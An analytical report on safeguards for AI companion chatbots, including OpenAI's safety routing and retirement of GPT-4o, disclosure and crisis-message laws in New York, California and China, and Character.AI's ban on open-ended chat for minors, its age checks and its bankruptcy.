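OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reports figures for the retrained GPT-5. In the table, "undesired" and "acceptable" are judgments under OpenAI's own guidelines for such conversations.

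| Subject of the conversation | Share of weekly users showing possible signs | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable responses in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

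The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to safety routing because they compare the model that many users had chosen with the one that would now answer them. The clinicians rated the new model clearly higher. But they came from a network that had helped OpenAI decide what a good response was, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores do not measure how the models perform in ordinary use.

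The automated scores are further evidence that the August removal was an incomplete safeguard. That month's version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in only 27% of the hardest conversations about mental health.

None of these figures measures how often the router is wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of rare, dangerous conversations. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would correctly reroute 45 of every 100,000 messages and wrongly reroute about 1,000. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

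### The complaint about timing

Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to the news report *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. The more specific complaint is that routing interrupts people when they are most vulnerable. A companion will probably keep its usual voice when a user asks for a recipe, but it may sound unfamiliar when the user confides that they can't stop crying, and the user could easily take the change as a rejection.

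The new model may also treat the relationship differently. OpenAI trained the updated GPT-5 to encourage connections with other people. In its published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. On the day it released these figures, OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Encouragement to connect with others is sensible advice for many lonely people, but it may sound like the start of a break-up when it comes from a persona that was affectionate one message earlier.

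The strength of the complaint depends on who gets rerouted. If a person may be about to attempt suicide, a safer answer justifies an unfamiliar voice, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that the answer usually is safer. The case for rerouting is much weaker for everyday sadness, where there is less danger to avert and the familiar voice may be much of the comfort. The clinicians rated the quality of responses, so their ratings can't show how much harm the interruption itself does. The complaint is about whether people keep talking, look for help elsewhere or close the app.

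OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that build up over time, using "safety summaries" that carry context forward in sensitive conversations. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This kind of safeguard gives the model more information but doesn't necessarily change which model generates the reply.

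### The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). The company gave two main reasons. The first was that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had improved in personality and creative work and offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The second was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

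OpenAI described this as a product decision and did not mention any danger from GPT-4o. Safety may still have played a part. OpenAI had publicly said that the model did worse than GPT-5 on emotional reliance, and Wu reports that a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, though one employee's post does not establish the company's motive.

The 0.1% figure also makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 0.1% of them would be half a million people. The number choosing GPT-4o on a given day may have been lower, but was probably still in the hundreds of thousands. The share was bound to be small because only paying customers could select the model.

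Users kept their old conversations, but newer models continued them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Developers could still reach a GPT-4o model through OpenAI's API, its interface for other software. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so even a user with the skill to move a companion to the API would not have recovered quite the same character.

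OpenAI also changed the replacement models. Three days before retiring GPT-4o, it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". On 11 March it retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's users. Users who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 lost that version within a month of losing GPT-4o.

### Who protested, and why

Lai studied the first protest using 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and marked whether each fitted any of ten descriptions. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. About 59% of the posts fitted none of the descriptions.

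Lai then asked what had turned individual disappointment into a campaign. Of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 27.7% also made demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief or betrayal. The demands were most common in posts that used words such as "forced", at 51.6%, but only 31 posts did so.

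Lai concludes that taking away users' choice, as well as the model, was a key trigger of the protest. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's experience that restoring the option answered many of the objections. But the statistics support it less strongly than they appear to. A complaint about losing a choice is already close to a demand for the right to choose, so some overlap is expected. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and posts by the same person are not independent evidence.

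Wu's study covers a longer period and more languages, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts. Of the roughly 22,900 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or response quality, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. About 8% of all interpretable posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour while it was still available.

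Both studies selected posts by a protest hashtag, so they describe the protesters and cannot show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions across cultures, also found a higher rate of emotional attachment in Japanese posts, which Lai's English sample would have missed.

The protests also don't show that GPT-5 was measurably colder. Users called GPT-4o's successors "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint on several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users may have correctly noticed a change in the character but mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

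*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts from a Reddit forum of the same name for people with AI partners. The forum had more than 27,000 members, and the posts dated from December 2024 to August 2025. Software grouped them by meaning into six themes, including coping with model updates and loss, and relationships with ChatGPT specifically. Many members had not been looking for a partner and had become attached while using a chatbot for something else. They would have had little reason to check beforehand whether the company promised to keep the character stable.

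Many of these members said their lives were better overall and few reported harm, though some acknowledged emotional dependence and some described deep grief after updates. The size of these groups is uncertain because the study used highly ranked posts, which are the ones a supportive community liked, and because there was only moderate agreement between two language models' classifications of the same posts.

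### Character.AI's PipSqueak 2

OpenAI published its reasons for each step, even if users disputed them. Character.AI's change to PipSqueak 2 is harder to classify. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* reports that the company removed several models that users liked and replaced them with the new one. One user found the new model generic and said that it tended to narrate actions without taking much part in the dialogue, a complaint about lost initiative as much as tone. Character.AI employees opened a Reddit feedback thread, which drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

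Character.AI's reason for introducing PipSqueak 2 is unclear. The model arrived alongside new filters, stricter age checks, more advertising and tighter limits on free use. 404 Media attributes the changes as a whole to the high cost of running AI models and to growing regulation, which would fit with PipSqueak 2 being cheaper to run, more cautious, or both. Without a statement from the company or a comparison of the models' safety, there is no good reason to count it as a safeguard, or to treat the blandness that users complained about as a side effect of one.

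## Reminders, break prompts and crisis messages that laws now require

A company can also add a safeguard by showing users extra messages, without changing the model or removing a feature. Lawmakers have favoured this approach since 2025. Laws now in force in New York, California and China require companion products to disclose that the persona is an AI and to respond in set ways when someone talks about suicide. China also requires prompts to take a break for all users, and California requires them for minors. These messages were added to companions that some people were already using when the laws took effect.

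### Who the laws cover

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (New York State, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). It applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). To be covered, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could try to claim that exemption for ChatGPT, even though some people treat it as a companion.

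California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, pure productivity tools, simple voice assistants and video game characters that talk only about the game. A general assistant is more likely to fall under this definition than under New York's.

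Five Chinese agencies issued interim measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text. The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They probably don't apply to providers abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

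| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the persona is an AI | Everyone, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Everyone, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human; known minors in any case | Everyone, with further pop-ups for users who show signs of dependence |
| Break or time prompt | None | Known minors, every three hours | Everyone, every two hours of continuous use |
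| Response to suicidal talk | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service, under a published protocol | Calming reply and encouragement to seek help; if life is clearly at risk, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health |

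The California test could exempt many products, since few reasonable adults would mistake Replika for a person. But the law doesn't explain how to apply the test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) suggests that companies may want to show the notice anyway, because users can sue. Adults may therefore see reminders that the law doesn't require.

The translated text of the Chinese rule applies the time prompt to anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours, although Latham & Watkins present it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

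MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve US states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's follow in July 2027, according to WashU Law. Washington's will require hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for detecting eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

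Some of the newer laws also restrict what a persona can do. Oregon's will require companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in minors. New York's governor signed a second law in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January. It bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California added limits on children's chatbot sessions in September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

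### No duty to warn users that a companion will change

Neither of the American laws in force requires a company to warn users before it changes or withdraws a companion. China's measures partly do, since a provider that stops its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. It must also let users copy their chat records, so they could save a companion's history before a shutdown.

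But China's duty to notify users applies only when a service stops. If new technology significantly changes a service, the provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator but does not have to tell users. Such a rule would not have required Luka to announce the end of erotic roleplay in 2023, or OpenAI to give notice before removing GPT-4o in August 2025, because both services continued.

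This gap may soon affect users of Character.AI. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney is starting the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million.

### How a timed message can misfire

An AI notice is meant to correct users who believe they are talking to a person, or to remind those who know it's an AI before they become too dependent. A break prompt is meant to interrupt a long session so that the user has to decide whether to continue. Both require little more than a timer and a banner, pop-up or line in the chat to show the message.

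A notice shown as a banner sits outside the conversation and does not affect the model. If the persona instead delivers the notice in its own voice, it breaks character. The notice may also enter the chat history, and the model could then treat it as part of the character.

Timed reminders also appear regardless of what the user is talking about, so they can interrupt a joke or a confession of grief. They can also fail to reach the people they are meant for. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for one hour every evening would see 365 opening notices a year but never a three-hour reminder. Neither American law defines a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether someone who chats for two hours, eats dinner and chats for two more should get a reminder.

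There is little direct evidence on break prompts in companion products. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested something similar, a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted 20 desk workers to take healthy breaks. The most common complaint, from eight of them, was that prompts arrived during demanding work, such as a presentation; they did not object to the prompts themselves. Skipping a prompt made the pet look sad, which one participant felt as a penalty. A companion that looked hurt when its user ignored a break prompt, or took the break, could also make the user feel penalised. China's measures partly address this by forbidding a service to keep the conversation going when a user asks to leave.

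It is also questionable whether AI companions are especially addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the trial assigned people to use a companion, so it is weak evidence about people who seek one out and talk to it for hours.

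### The case against reminders

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may fail to reduce dependence and could hurt isolated users. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasoning.

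The researchers start from studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know the companion isn't human and become attached anyway. In their own study of Replika users, people formed long friendships and romances with the product even though its maker openly advertised it as an AI. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human might strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it as intended.

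They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Research on what they call a "bittersweet paradox" describes users who are comforted by a companion but sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make someone feel even more alone if the companion is their only support. In the worst case, they fear, a person told that the companion does not exist in this reality might try to leave this reality to join it. They point to a young person whose last message before suicide expressed such a wish. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that the direction of cause and effect is unclear.

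There is strong evidence that users already know their companion is artificial, which undermines the idea that a notice protects them by informing them. The argument that reminders do harm is more speculative. It is not obvious why reminding users of something they already know would make them confide more. The sadness that users describe arose without mandatory notices, so it isn't evidence that notices increase sadness. None of the suicide cases shows that a reminder played a part.

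The enacted text of New York's law requires only a statement that "the user is not communicating with a human", although Higley's article says the law requires a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted wording seems less likely to hurt someone who believes that a companion cares about them.

#### What an experiment found

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the required notice. In the study, 2,610 people each spent eight turns discussing a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". Two other groups saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one group's warning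 also described the harm this could do.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, or whether they wanted to use it again. On all of these measures, the difference from the unlabelled group was less than 0.08 standard deviations, which is very small. The banner also had no detectable effect on how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

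The more explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, but did not reliably reduce its influence on their judgment. People also felt just as understood as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which would explain why a warning aimed at people's reasoning has so little effect.

These results make it less likely that a notice will loosen users' attachment or upset most of them, but they can't rule out harm to a few. If 5% of users are isolated and a notice lowers how understood they feel by half a standard deviation, the average for all users would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, far less than the 0.15 the study was designed to detect. The participants were also not companion users, and the researchers did not measure distress.

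*CompanionSim* (2026) found slightly lower trust when an AI mentioned its own nature, but the study's conversations were synthetic, so this is weak evidence about real attachments.

In an interview for Kokal's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Laestadius explains why better evidence is scarce. Researchers would need to study people in emotional crisis, but those conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and ethics approval is hard to get. The companies hold the relevant data, and Laestadius would like them to share it and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

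#### What supporters can answer

In its health advisory on AI, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association encourages developers to build in reminders that a chatbot isn't human. Supporters reason that these reminders make people less likely to become too dependent on it. No experiment on attached users seems to back this up. A better argument is that a reminder could affect how people feel about a companion even if it tells them nothing new. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know a companion isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient".

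The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Laestadius thinks a chatbot should never lie about what it is, and that companies should not be allowed to market one ambiguously. That would support an honest answer whenever a user asks and a clear notice at sign-up. The disagreement is about repeated reminders to people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, especially during a painful conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to pause these reminders. New York's law has no exception for painful conversations.

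### Crisis messages

A crisis message is triggered by the content of the conversation rather than by elapsed time. Typically, a filter on the user's messages triggers it, and the user sees a helpline such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The message is meant to connect the user with a person who can judge the danger and arrange help.

This filter will sometimes be wrong. It may react to a suicidal character in a story and miss an indirect statement such as "I'll be with you soon". Even a correct alert may not help much if the user dismisses it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) was designed to count how many times, up to ten, a user could refuse outside help and the chatbot would still recommend it. A pop-up with a phone number names a specific source of help, which is one of the paper's standards, drawn partly from clinical guidelines.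 But it doesn't ask what stops the person from using that help or persist more when the danger is greater, as other standards require.

Chatbots have often responded badly to users in crisis. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found significant gaps in how they handled a person at risk of suicide, including a failure to assess the risk. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Both findings are about what chatbots write, and don't show whether a referral leads anyone to call or how a user attached to the chatbot feels on receiving one.

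From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not what happened afterwards, so the reports won't show whether the referrals helped. The count would also rise if a classifier often mistook horror stories for suicide threats.

Neither American law requires a company to end the conversation when a user mentions suicide, though SB 243 bars a chatbot from operating without a suicide protocol. A company may still decide to end it, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a closed chat can't give dangerous advice. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo found Replika users describing suicidal feelings after their companion had behaved in ways far outside what they expected. A sudden scripted reply or a locked chat could have the same effect on someone already in danger. No experiment appears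 to have compared ending a conversation with leaving it open, so the safer choice for now is probably to show the helpline beside the chat and let the person keep talking.

China's requirement that providers reach a user's guardian or emergency contact could save someone who would ignore a helpline number. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review, includes the similar suggestion that users could name a trusted person to contact in an emergency. However, a mistaken call reveals a private conversation to a relative, and fear of such a call may stop people from confiding at all. The Chinese rule limits this risk by reserving contact for cases such as a clearly evident threat to life or serious financial loss.

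### Required messages or a duty of care

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out the position of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF argues that legislators are copying rules that already failed for social media. It opposes warning labels, time limits set by law, age checks for every user and bans for minors. It would prefer parents to set the limits and children's devices to signal to apps that the user is underage. It does favour rules on children's conversations with chatbots about suicide.

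The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports ITIF's doubts about labels. ITIF prefers parental controls, but these don't help lonely adults, and they depend on parents who know which apps their children use and have the time to manage them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies can too easily drop voluntary promises, and that this testing would probably have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before release.

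A duty of care would make a company responsible for whether its safeguard works, whereas a company can comply with a reminder law by showing a message that has no effect. But "reasonably foreseeable" is vague, and a company worried about lawsuits might remove features that help people. The group's proposal also concerns harm to minors, so a company would have no new duty to find out whether a reminder or a locked chat had hurt an adult.

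## Closing open-ended chat to minors

Reminders and crisis messages let users keep chatting. In November 2025, after trying several milder safeguards, Character.AI began barring users under 18 from open-ended chat. Less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy. The figures it gave the court suggest this was mainly due to the cost of running its models rather than the ban.

### From the first lawsuit to the ban

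Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021. In 2024 they returned to Google with dozens of colleagues as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Weeks later Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long, intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots.

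Blake and colleagues point out that Setzer was playing a part himself, in a roleplay with a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the roleplay extended into deeply personal matters. The character was not designed as a therapist. Filters have particular trouble with such conversations because a real confession can sound like a line from the story.

Other families then sued over sexual content or over encouragement of suicide, self-harm or violence. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The settlements left open whether a court would have held the company responsible.

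The company's first safeguards still let teenagers have open-ended chats. It added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more cautious model for users under 18, with stricter filters, particularly on romantic content. In March 2025 it introduced a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the platform and which characters they had talked to, but not what they had talked about.

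A separate model for teenagers is in principle a well-targeted safeguard, since it changes how personas respond to them without affecting adults' companions. But it could protect only teenagers the company knew were under 18, and it still left them with a companion available at any hour. The parental email was weaker because it told parents about a problem without giving them a way to limit it. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General still accused Character.AI of lacking parental controls and adequate content filters.

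On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). The company said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly. Tightening the filters again looked inadequate to address this concern, since no filter would stop a 14-year-old from spending every evening with a character that never writes anything forbidden.

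Until the ban, minors could chat for two hours a day, a limit that the company planned to lower in steps. Blake and colleagues cite company figures showing average use of 75 minutes a day, so the first limit probably made no difference to many teenagers. But they also mention anecdotal reports of 14-year-olds who had used the site for more than seven hours in a single day. Such a user would have lost most of that time immediately and the rest within four weeks.

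Character.AI took longer than planned to end minors' access to open-ended chat. Colin Adams, chief executive at the time of its bankruptcy, said in a sworn court declaration that the company spent several months from October 2025 restricting these chats before eliminating them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

Teenagers could still use the rest of the platform. The main replacement for chat was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format described in YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. Teenagers pick the characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds. Character.AI promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats.

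Stories changes the form of the interaction as well as its content. The model could still write an unsuitable scene, so the company needs filters. But a teenager choosing what a character does next has much less opportunity to confide in it or build a relationship with it over months. Safety advocates quoted by YPulse were unconvinced, and the Kentucky Attorney General objected that the ban left other harmful features open to minors.

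### How the age check sorts users

Character.AI needed to know which of its users were minors before it could ban them from chatting. A company can ask for a birth date or an identity document, or estimate age from a person's face or behaviour. Character.AI announced that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including the identity-checking service Persona.

An age model scores accounts much as a content filter scores messages. It estimates how likely the user is to be under 18 from evidence such as mentions of a school exam or a parent's rules. The company sets a threshold, and accounts that score above it get the version for minors unless the user proves they are an adult.

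Research on teenagers' posts gives some idea of how accurate such age estimates can be. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, used a language model to judge whether Reddit posts were likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were correctly labelled, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. Character.AI should do better because it has months of conversation to go on rather than one post, but an adult who plays a schoolchild in a story could still look younger than a teenager who writes only fantasy.

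Character.AI has to choose whether to wrongly admit more minors or wrongly lock out more adults. When it announced the ban, it had about 20 million monthly users, about 10% of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. That is roughly 2 million minors and 18 million adults. The age model's real error rates are not public, but as a hypothetical example, if it correctly flagged 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 3% of the adults, it would let 200,000 minors through and lock out 540,000 adults.

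With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 97% of minors but wrongly flag 10% of adults. Only 60,000 minors would get through, but 1.8 million adults, almost half of all flagged users, would be locked out. Catching each extra minor would mean wrongly flagging nine more adults.

An adult mistakenly flagged as a minor can usually regain access by proving their age. For some this is a small inconvenience, but for others it means attaching their face or legal name to sexual fantasies or confessions they had shared under a nickname. Some will refuse or have no suitable document, and they will lose the companion altogether.

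A minor whom the company mistakes for an adult gets the adult version, without the teen model and its stricter filters, because those also depend on knowing the user's age. Before the ban, teenagers gave up relatively little by being honest about their age. The ban gave those who wanted to keep a companion a much stronger reason to lie, so it may have moved some minors from the more cautious version to the adult one, though nobody has published a count.

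A company that judges its age check by complaints will tend to make it too lenient, because adults who are mistakenly locked out will complain, while children who are mistakenly let through usually won't.

### What teenagers lost and kept

The ban took effect for many teenagers in the last week of November 2025. Jones reported their dismay in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Character.AI's website was then receiving about 184 million visits a month from users of all ages. Judging what the teenagers lost requires knowing what they used the chatbots for.

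Blake and colleagues studied Character.AI's Discord server, whose members were mostly female or non-binary (61.9%). They analysed the themes of members' discussions without assigning tasks or asking questions. They chose the server because teenagers there talked to each other about their own use of AI, which researchers rarely get to see.

They identified three purposes for using characters: regulating one's emotions (restoration), experimenting creatively (exploration) and working out one's identity (transformation). They also sorted the characters that young people made and used into seven types: the Soother, Narrator, Trickster, Icon, Dark Soul, Proxy and Mirror.

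Stories can replace only some of these uses of chat. It suits exploration best, because a teenager can still put favourite characters into new situations. But most of the Discord members had created their own characters, and choosing between plot branches gives them less to invent than writing half the dialogue. Stories works poorly for restoration, because someone who wants to calm down after a fight with a friend needs to be able to say what happened. Trying out an identity, such as a new name or a different way of talking, also depends on the user's own words.

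These are inferences from what the members did before the ban, because the researchers did not follow them afterwards. An ordinary teenager who sometimes chatted with a cartoon character for fun would also have lost less than these keen users.

Blake and colleagues also warn against reading too much distress into what young people write to chatbots. They argue that some research on harmful chats appears to include playful trolling, and that many young people see AI as a game, an interactive diary or a coping tool more than as a friend. If so, the ban stopped a lot of harmless play to prevent harm to a smaller group. But chats that start as play may not stay safe, since Setzer's conversations also began as fantasy.

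Namvarpour and colleagues looked more directly at that smaller group. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. A language model classified 6,511 of the matching posts as likely to come from teenagers, then extracted short quotations from them. The researchers kept only the quotations that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 from 3,930 posts. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers interpreted the groups as 53 topics.

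The young users said companions gave them comfort and recognition and let them practise difficult conversations. Many of the posts also described emotional dependence, companions that replaced friends, and trouble at school. Some teenagers complained that characters became romantic or sexual against their wishes. Users could feel guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial, which fits the evidence that reminders of this add little to what users already know.

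The study is weak evidence of how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for signs of overreliance and told the model to favour quotations about dependence and distress, so troubled users were bound to be prominent. They also could not confirm anyone's age. The study is better evidence of how reliance develops. In it, the same qualities that make a companion comforting, such as answering at 2 a.m. and remembering last week's argument, also make it hard to give up.

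A ban is therefore a blunt safeguard, ending the dependence and the comfort on the same day both for teenagers who needed help to stop and for those who were doing fine. Namvarpour and colleagues would prefer designs that let users control a companion's memory and take their data with them, and that support them emotionally when they leave. Character.AI took a modest step in that direction by gradually lowering its time limit before the ban. The ban's overall effect on teenagers' safety also depends on what they did next, and small chatbot sites have tried to recruit Character.AI's former users.

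The case for the ban is strongest where milder measures have already failed. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which companions continued sexual conversations after users had said they were minors. If a company can't reliably stop its model from doing this, it has good reason to close open-ended chat to minors until it can.

### Removing the characters or changing the answers

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that internal guidelines at Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta responded by training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm with them. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. The suspension also applied to people who had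 given an adult birth date but whom Meta's software flagged as probably younger.

Meta restricted teenagers' access by type of persona, so they could still use its general assistant, whereas Character.AI restricted open-ended conversation. Removing Meta's characters takes away the personas most obviously designed for relationships, but it does less to address attachment to an ordinary assistant, which many of ChatGPT's companion users had developed.

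OpenAI keeps chat open to teenagers and relies mainly on changing how its assistant responds to them. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Two months later, Common Sense Media found that its crisis referrals were unreliable. This illustrates the main danger of keeping chat open, which is that the model has to respond well every time a teenager confides in it, even late in a long chat.

Stories largely avoids that danger because it gives teenagers little chance to confide, but this also leaves it little chance to respond to those who need help. If ChatGPT for Teens made good referrals, it might reach some teenagers who would not have told a person. Common Sense Media's result weakens that argument for the current product but doesn't rule out a better one.

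The three designs also differ in how much an adult loses when mistaken for a minor. OpenAI has said that it will give people the version for minors when it is unsure of their age, and let adults prove that they are older. An adult misclassified there can still use the assistant, with more restrictions. At Meta, the same adult would lose the characters but keep the assistant, while at Character.AI they would lose the open-ended chat they came for. A company that imposes a harsher restriction on minors therefore needs a more accurate age check, or at least a quick way to correct its mistakes.

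### What the ban did to the business

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if nobody bought it.

The company seems to have lost more users since announcing the ban than the departure of minors could explain. In the declaration reported by Rijo, Adams gave a figure of about 12 million monthly users, compared with the 20 million reported when the company announced the ban. Minors made up only about 2 million of those 20 million, so about 18 million users would have remained even if every minor had left.

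The ban could therefore account directly for about a quarter of the apparent fall, and perhaps less, because some minors stayed for Stories. But there may have been more minors than the company thought. Some adults may have left because of the new age checks, the advertising or the unpopular new models. Part of the fall may not be real. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether the 12 million figure came from before or after the ban, and the company may have counted users differently in 2025.

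The evidence on revenue is clearer. In August 2026, nine months after the deadline for the ban, Character.AI's revenue was $5.3 million, the highest monthly total it ever reached. That was about a quarter higher than in late 2025, when eWeek reported that the company was on track for annual revenue of $50 million, or about $4.2 million a month. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, introduced in mid-2025, grew from about $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026.

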